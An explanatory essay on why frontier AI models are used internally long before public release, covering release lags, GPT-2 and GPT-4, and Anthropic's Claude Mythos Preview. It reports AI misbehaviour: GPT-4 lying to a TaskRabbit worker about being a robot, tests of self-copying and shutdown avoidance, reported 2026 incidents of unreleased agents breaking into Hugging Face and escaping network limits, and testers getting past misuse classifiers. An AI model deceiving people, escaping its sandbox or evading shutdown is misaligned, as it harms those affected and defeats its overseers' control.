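# Why advanced AI systems may exist long before they are available: legal, regulatory and strategic limits on release

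## What it means for a model to exist but not be available

An AI developer usually has a working model for weeks or months before customers can use it. The delay matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable yet built, which come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the delay is ordinary engineering, and some comes from laws, government requests, safety rules and commercial calculation. A few models are never released to the public. The stakes rise as models approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. The developer would have such a system first, and for some time everyone else might be unable to try it or even know it existed.

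### From training run to product

A developer first pretrains a model by having it predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text and code, and adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) after each error. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions badly. To fix this, staff train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This further training also teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

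Outsiders have usually learned about unreleased models only through rumour and hints from executives. A small exception began in November 2026. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI had agreed to give four organisations that test or study AI models (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to things such as source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. Goodfire's researchers are to analyse models while they are being trained.

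The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and automated systems, whether or not the developer ever releases it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of 18 November 2026, treats this as a separate stage between research in sealed-off environments and deployment to customers. The model's access changes at this stage. Staff may let it reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language account of the same statement.

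Researchers differ on which systems to count. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts only those that the developer keeps exclusively to itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can buy the same model.

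Testing runs alongside internal use, and much of the remaining work is product engineering. According to *Under the Radar*, a 2026 policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank, engineers make sure the model refuses harmful requests, build infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve its performance on important tasks. A few outsiders get a partial view of the model at this stage. Anthropic and OpenAI have given government testers non-public versions of their misuse classifiers, the separate models that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. The testers came from CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models) and its British counterpart. Charnock and colleagues recount that the testers found ways past the classifiers and that the companies used the findings to strengthen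 the classifiers. The public learns of such work afterwards, if at all, typically from the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Limited release then gives access to selected outside organisations or people, and general availability gives it to any customer in the countries served. The last step has the largest effect on what the public can know about a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as products of external use. These do not require the company's consent, and internal use does not generate them.

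The public can learn of a model through a leak and then read an unusually full description of it without getting access, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic deployed the first version internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from that June. In late March security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished files in an unsecured data store. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the files included a draft announcement of the model, and that Anthropic had to confirm the model existed. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* notes that on 7 April the company published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic opened the model to a chosen group of technology partners the same day, but everyone else still had no access.

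### Ability, use and access

People who argue about when AGI will arrive are often making different claims. They may mean that a system can do the work, that its developer uses it for that work, or that other people are allowed to use it. Each of the first two can be true while the next is false.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is a clear example. The company announced it in December 2024 and released it four months later. In January 2025, o3 existed, but ordinary customers could not buy access to it.

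Whether the forecast "AGI by 2029" proves right can depend on whether it refers to ability, use or access. A developer might finish a qualifying system in October 2029, start using it for its own research in February 2030, and open it to customers in early 2031. A forecaster who meant ability would be right, one who meant use would be off by about two months, and one who meant access would be off by more than a year.

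Each claim also rests on different evidence. The evidence for ability is test results, which the developer holds. Even the developer may learn of an ability late because, as Stix and colleagues point out, companies discover what their internal systems can do partly by using them and running into failures. Outsiders learn about use, if at all, from company statements about how much code a model wrote. Access is the only one of the three that anybody can check. The discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, contains a blunt test of access, which is whether PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, can use Claude 6.

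Targets and forecasts seldom specify whether they concern a model's existence or its availability. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is about ability and internal use, and does not commit the company to selling one. *Model access for third-parties* considers it more likely than not that superhuman AI researchers will stay off general sale until developers have reached superintelligence, and gives a chance of perhaps 10% that the models of mid-2026 are the last generation that practically anyone can buy. These are one writer's guesses, but someone who shares them can consistently expect AGI to exist within a few years and to become available much later or never.

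### What holds a model back

The most direct constraint on availability is a legal order. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control powers to bar foreign persons from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all users.

Under a regulatory condition, by contrast, the developer may release the model once it has complied. California's SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report on catastrophic risks before it releases a frontier model, which the law defines by the amount of computation used in training. It also requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. It can be hard to tell whether such a rule caused a particular delay. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compiled 375 model releases from eight years to investigate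 this in those two markets.

A government request is not legally binding. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement under which US agencies can test a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A company can decline, but it may not want to antagonize the government that also issues its export licences.

A developer's own policy can also limit release. Many such policies name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview broadly because it judged that doing so would be irresponsible. A policy can also take effect well before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a requirement for continuing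 any frontier reinforcement-learning run, so a model that fails the standard may never be finished.

Contracts can also limit who has access to a model. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, covered only technology short of AGI. If OpenAI's board had declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft's licence would not have covered the new system.

The remaining reasons to withhold a model are strategic ones of cost, secrecy and competitive advantage. Google has encouraged its engineers to use "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant it keeps internal, and *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a developer gains little by selling rivals the tools that speed up its own research. A model may also be too expensive to serve to millions of people until engineers make it cheaper to run.

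A company can have several reasons for withholding a model at once, and the one it gives may not be the deciding one. For example, delaying a release for safety also saves computing power, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which reason led to the delay.

### Why the strongest systems appear inside first

In an April 2025 report for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are a frontier developer's scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that could do their job might therefore be worth far more to the developer if it were used internally than if it were sold. The company could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions and build a better model sooner, which would speed up the one after that. The first developer to reach AGI may also take most of the profits, which gives developers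 good reason to keep their best systems away from competitors who would otherwise buy them. Stix and colleagues conclude that a growing number of systems will run only inside their developers, possibly for as long as they are in use. Safe Superintelligence, the company that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started, has said that its one product will be a safe superintelligence, so it would not release anything it builds before then, perhaps including AGI.

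They acknowledged that their evidence for an existing trend was weak. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee claimed that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Neither example shows that developers were holding models back for longer than before.

Withholding their best models could limit the revenue developers need to pay for their computers. One reader of *Model access for third-parties* asked how developers could keep revenue growing without selling better models. Another answered that they could keep selling smaller models, improved by further training, while using the largest one only internally. That seems workable for a while, and customers would still see steady improvement. Whether it is profitable depends on how much research labour the internal model replaces, which is what outsiders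 are least able to estimate.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, makes the safety side of the case most plainly. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, objected to concentrating safety tests just before release. That approach suits cars, which mainly endanger the people who buy and drive them, but a powerful model can harm people who never use it while it is still inside the company. Spies or criminals may steal the weights, even if the company stops using the model and trains nothing further. An employee may misuse the model. The model itself may pursue goals nobody intended, sabotage research, or copy its own weights to outside computers, and METR thought this could happen even during training. A test just before release comes after these risks have already arisen. METR wanted to keep such tests, because they protect against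 malicious customers, but also to have tests for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, better security for the weights, and more openness about models the public cannot see.

Stix and colleagues add that protections may be weaker inside the company. Developers run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. An internal system may also have permission to read and change the company's code and launch experiments on its hardware. Stix and colleagues worry most that a scheming system, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developer does not share, could help build its own successors, or that a small group of people could use the internal system to gather power unnoticed. They call much of this speculative because there was no public evidence about what internal systems were allowed to do.

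Two incidents in 2026 reportedly involved unreleased models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes the attack to unreleased models. ITHome reports that on 20 September a model still in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access, after which OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Both incidents were far less severe than the worst scenarios in the 2025 papers, but they establish METR's narrower point, because no customer could use the models involved and a test scheduled for release day would have come too late.

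*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that if an internal model helps to build the next one, delaying only the public release lets the most dangerous use continue while the public sees less of it. The essay tentatively advises delaying release only if development and internal use slow down too.

### How much a lag hides

The release lag is the time from a model's first substantial internal use to its general availability. The internal-public gap is the difference in ability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use.

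The lag between a model's existence and its availability depends on which release is counted. For Mythos Preview, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, count at least six weeks between internal availability and the announcement, which matches the dates of 24 February and 7 April. But the announcement brought only limited release, and in late June, four months after internal availability began, the model was still not generally available. For the industry as a whole, the America First Policy Institute puts undisclosed models about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, without citing a source, and *Model access for third-parties* guesses that the gap will be three to six months in the years ahead.

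Even when a model is released without delay, the public can still have access to less than the developer does. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research, so a customer who had it on the first day still had a less capable model than Anthropic's staff. Price, usage limits and a ban on further training of the model can have a similar effect.

The capability gap between an unreleased model and the best public one depends on the lag between them and the rate of progress. A common measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, both put the doubling time of this length at about four months. If the length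 doubles every *D* months, a model *L* months ahead can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With a four-month doubling time, a seven-month lag gives a factor of 2^1.75, or about 3.4. If the best public model can handle an eight-hour task, a model seven months ahead could handle one of about 27 hours.

The other measure is the Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rises by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month.

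| Lag | Factor in task length, doubling every four months | Points on Epoch's index, at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 | 2 |
| Four months | 2 | 5 |
| Seven months | 3.4 | 9 |
| One year | 8 | 15 |

Nine points is slightly more than the gap of about eight between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The figures depend on the assumed rate of progress, though. With a doubling time of seven months, a seven-month lag would mean a twofold gap. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the index. At that faster rate of two points a month, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of 14 points. The two averages may not convert neatly into each other, especially when the leading score moves in jumps, so 9 is a rough figure that could be much too low.

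The table also assumes a steady rate of progress. If AI speeds up AI research, the same lag will mean a larger gap in capability each year. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with projections from the AI Futures model, which forecasts how much AI speeds up software research. In June 2028, the newest internal model multiplies the speed by 2.8 and a model three months older by about 2. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9, and by May 2029 they are 1,700 and 84. The advantage of being three months ahead therefore grows from a factor of 1.4 to about 20 within a year. These projections are speculative and probably overstate the loss to outsiders, since most of them do work that gains less from AI than software research does.

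A more basic problem is that the rates are based mainly on models that outsiders could test. The calculation assumes that a developer's unreleased models continue the same trend for a few more months. If unreleased models have begun to improve faster than released ones, the public figures would show the change only after those models were released.

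## GPT-2 and GPT-4: two early delays

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, and it had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Both were among the most capable language models of their time. OpenAI announced the GPT-2 delay on the day it began, but did not disclose the GPT-4 delay until the day it released the model.

### GPT-2: a delay announced in advance

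OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, but it also made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Even on popular topics, only about half of its samples were reasonable.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. The company called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that fewer organisations would have such a model at first, giving researchers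 time to discuss the consequences before it spread. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

The plan to release the model in steps came later. MIT Technology Review traces the term "staged release" to May 2019, when OpenAI put out a second, larger version. The dates and sizes below come from Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which is OpenAI's own report on the episode. (The company's first posts gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models.)

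| Date | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% | First version of the report |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report, a stronger detector |

Releasing GPT-2 in stages mattered because OpenAI was giving away the weights and could not recall them once thousands of people had downloaded them. Each smaller model gave OpenAI a chance to see how people used it before releasing the next.

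Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers: curious or ideological amateurs, people with enough programming skill to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. On the forums, they found people discussing misuse but no clear sharing of malicious code. Those people showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the discussion. They could see far less of the top tier, though they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

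This evidence could not show whether withholding the model had been necessary. The forum users had only the smaller versions, and one would expect them to be inactive whether GPT-2 was harmless, the delay worked, or the capable attackers stayed hidden.

Four research partners had access to the larger models and could test the danger more directly. The standard agreement barred them from passing the model on or using it commercially. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. This was a small limited release, years before the term became common for frontier models.

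Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' texts out of 10. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full model. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material and got usable propaganda for each. OpenAI's best detector also caught only about 95% of the full model's text, and OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

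By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was holding back. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

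OpenAI had little idea how soon others would replicate GPT-2. Laboratories keep unpublished work private, and Solaiman and colleagues write that the company was largely unable to find out how far other efforts had got. A developer that delays a release to slow the spread of an ability needs this information, but its competitors have no particular reason to share it.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, citing minimal evidence of misuse and useful applications such as completing code and correcting grammar. Other developers had already released larger language models, so holding back the last version gave little protection. OpenAI said it had kept to the schedule anyway to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

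### Whether OpenAI exaggerated the danger

Much of the press reported that OpenAI had built something "too dangerous to release". In its own post, OpenAI had cited only "concerns about malicious applications", but The Next Web was still using the stronger phrase on the day the full model came out, in the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

Some critics accused OpenAI of staging a publicity stunt, a charge discussed in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay by a former OpenAI intern. The former intern found the model impressive. In late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context, and GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns shocked him. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued more narrowly that, whether or not OpenAI was right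 to withhold the model, hinting at dangers without backing them up carries its own risks.

Defenders of the delay replied that GPT-2 itself mattered less than getting into the habit of checking models for possible misuse. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could only continue sustainably if developers considered how people might misuse a model. OpenAI's announcement had likewise said that the field would eventually need norms about what to publish, and offered the decision as a case study. On this view, it was fine to practise on a model that might turn out to be fairly harmless. The Gradient also published the opposite case, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*.

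The critics seem closer to right about GPT-2 itself, since nine months of monitoring found so little. The attempt to set a norm partly succeeded. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of their own model, GROVER, and the company AI21 released only a version similar in size to the public models. But the norm was voluntary, so it could delay release only until a capable group disagreed with it, and the Brown group was free to ignore it.

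Publicity also worked against the policy it was meant to explain. Other laboratories learned from the announcement what they could build, and by OpenAI's own account it drew the attention of the people the company was worried about. But it also allowed outsiders to examine and dispute the company's reasons while the decision was still open.

### GPT-4: a delay disclosed afterwards

Only a small group of people could have had that argument about GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. The company did not date its first substantial internal use, so the seven months between these dates only approximate the release lag.

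OpenAI attributes six of those months to safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement of the model. From August it recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and disinformation to try to make the model behave badly. Staff then used the results to train it further. For example, an early version gave steps for making a dangerous chemical, but the launch version refused.

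OpenAI used GPT-4 itself for part of this work. Copies of the model used a written rubric to classify its answers, for example as a good refusal, an evasive one or a harmful answer. The training procedure then rewarded the good answers. OpenAI was therefore using an unreleased model to help produce the version that customers would get.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, also had early access. Its researchers tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers could not train the model further for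 the task, and they never had the version released to the public, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better.

The months of safety work seem to have changed the model's behaviour much more than its ability. OpenAI found that the pretrained model and the finished one did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and concluded that the exam ability came mainly from pretraining. If so, most of that ability already existed in August 2022.

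GPT-4 therefore illustrates the gap between internal and public models unusually well. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it ran on GPT-3.5, which scored around the bottom 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-4 scored around the top 10%. Anyone testing ChatGPT that winter to find out how good language models were at law would have got an answer that was already months out of date. Later training may have improved GPT-4's answers to the exam's essay questions, so the gap in August 2022 could have been smaller than the difference in final scores, though it is unlikely to have been small.

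OpenAI also considered waiting longer. It worried that the release would intensify competition and lead companies to cut corners on safety, so it asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect these risks. They predicted that either another six months' delay or a quieter publicity campaign would reduce the acceleration in competition. OpenAI released the model in March without the extra delay. The system card discloses the forecast but doesn't explain why the company decided against waiting, and outsiders could read it only after the decision had been made.

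Even after GPT-4 launched, outsiders knew less about how OpenAI had built it than they had known about GPT-2 on the day the company withheld that model. The GPT-4 Technical Report does not give the model's size, the computation used to train it or details of its dataset. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving them out.

### Bing and the unnamed model

Some members of the public had already been using GPT-4 for weeks. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to people on a waiting list. Microsoft said the chatbot used a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, but did not name it. On 14 March Microsoft confirmed on its Bing blog that the model was GPT-4, customised for search, and that anyone who had tried the preview in the previous five weeks had used an early version. OpenAI thanks the Bing team in its acknowledgements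 for help with "safe deployment" but does not say there that the chatbot had been running GPT-4.

The public therefore had no access at all for closer to six months than seven. But these users did not know which model they were using, and they had no system card or published test results to compare with what they saw.

The Bing preview also suggests that release does not always inform the public. A developer could use a system of AGI-level ability in an ordinary product, perhaps with tight limits on what it may do, without telling customers which model they were using. Customers would probably notice that the product had improved, but they would find it much harder to work out how capable the underlying model was, especially if their version had been customised for a narrow purpose.

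GPT-2 and GPT-4 had delays of similar length, so the length of a delay is a poor guide to what outsiders could know. In 2019 outsiders knew GPT-2's size, the reasons for the delay and the planned next step, and they could try to build their own version. From August 2022 OpenAI decided who could test GPT-4, when to release it and, eventually, how to describe what had happened.

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 as a free download, but it kept GPT-4's weights and ran the model on computers that it or its partners controlled, so it could correct or withdraw the model later. A developer can start with hosted access and publish the weights afterwards, but it may lose control of the timing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI tried this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. By 2026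 a developer could publicise a model, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, while keeping its weights closed, as with GPT-4. Anthropic did this when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations.

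## Claude Mythos Preview: a model announced but offered only to selected organisations

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. About 50 outside organisations had access to it by April 2026. The public got its first model of the same class in June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview.

### From internal use to public release

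Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. Staff therefore spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour before opening an early version to wide internal use on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. They had not done such a review for any earlier model.

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access so they can secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

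| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff (early version) | 0 |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, announced with Project Glasswing | 42 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | 98 |
| 9 June | The public, to Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class | 105 |
| 6 October | Security professionals who pass a check, to newer models | 224 |

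The first interval, from 24 February to 7 April, is exactly six weeks. Maheshwari and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sensibly say "at least" six weeks, because the people who trained and reviewed the model must have used it before 24 February. But Anthropic had the model to itself for less time than that. Many partners had been using it for several weeks by 7 April, so limited release probably began in March, before Anthropic announced anything.

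Fable 5 came out 63 days after the announcement, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). In the system card for the June models, Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. The 105 days are therefore how long the public waited for a model of this class. Mythos Preview itself has no release lag to measure, because Anthropic moved on to newer models without putting it on general sale.

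Fable 5 also lacked the ability that had caused the delay. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it hands high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model too. (Customers had Fable 5 for only three days before the US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw it.)

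In October, more than seven months after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, customers still needed approval to use the models for advanced security work. Customers who wanted help with ordinary programming waited less than half as long. The company's expanded verification programme has three tiers, and members get Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer requests blocked.

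### The argument for a head start

Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release "largely" because of the model's cyber abilities. In the weeks before the announcement, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

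Attackers and defenders can both use this ability, so it matters who gets it first. Attackers can exploit a flaw until the developer fixes it and users install the fix. Defenders who get the model first can remove many flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls this "a head start". The company expected it to be brief, since other developers would soon have models with similar abilities. To help defenders use that time, it promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

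In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic explains that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses for catastrophic risks. The company judged those risks to be low, and it expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The decision was therefore discretionary, and an outsider could not have predicted it by reading the policy.

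The head start is only useful if defenders can fix flaws quickly. By the time of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, faster than people could verify, report and patch them. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He complained that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

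Schneier's point about patching is serious, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender has found but not fixed. But it does not show that Anthropic should have released the model. Attackers with the same model could have searched for the same flaws while the developers worked through their backlog, so slow patching is also a reason to give defenders a longer head start.

Anthropic also had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash in April, which is a short code computed from a written description of the flaw. When the company later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text is the same as in April. Until then, readers cannot judge whether the flaw was real or how serious it was.

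The plan also depended on keeping the model away from everyone else. On the day of the announcement, a small group in a private online forum got unauthorised access to the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Little is publicly known about what they did with it.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the most detailed independent test. The main exercise in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

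Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, finishing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which are short exercises in breaking into a target system. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for doing things that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. The model also failed a second exercise, which simulated an industrial site.

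AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that this version had completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. Two equally good models could easily differ by three successes in ten attempts, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. The second exercise is stronger evidence, because no model had completed it before and the newer version did so in three of ten attempts.

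The newer version was the one Anthropic had given to Glasswing partners on 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If so, AISI's April results, the best independent evidence available that month, described a weaker model than the one partners were already using.

METR's result has the same problem. METR measured an early version in March and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. To get such a figure, METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

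METR cautions that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. AISI ran into a similar limit with its separate set of short cyber tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that AISI expected to take an expert more than eight hours, and did so on every attempt. Both organisations could tell that the model was near or beyond the limit of their tests, but not how far beyond.

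METR added the result to its public chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks after it made the measurement. Until then, the newest Anthropic model on the chart was Opus 4.6. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it publishes an estimate once it is confident in the number and the model is public. It also warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

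Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a large advance at that task.

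The evidence about finding new flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, received one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Other AI tools had already scanned the code, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than those tools.

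Schneier's claim that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws is therefore plausible for some software, though he states it more confidently than the evidence supports. Anthropic's case for caution does not depend entirely on Mythos being better at finding flaws. A model that quickly turns known flaws into working attacks is dangerous even if other tools can find those flaws, because many organisations are slow to install fixes.

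These results also suggest how long the head start could last. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about four months of ordinary progress behind the version the partners had. In AISI's May results, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, as the earlier version of Mythos Preview had in April. So another developer had matched part of Mythos Preview's ability within weeks, though the partners still had a better version. Sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. That is only modestly reassuring about Mythos Preview, because the two models looked equal mainly in comparisons that used the earlier version or benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum.

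### Whether cost also kept it from general sale

Before the announcement, Anthropic had also identified cost as a reason to wait. The draft that leaked in March described a large model that was "very expensive" to serve and that the company would have to make "much more efficient before any general release", as The Information reported in *Anthropic's Success Sparks Server Crunch*. Anthropic's annualised sales had already more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and Claude had become less reliable because the company could not add servers quickly enough.

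The price fits this explanation. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

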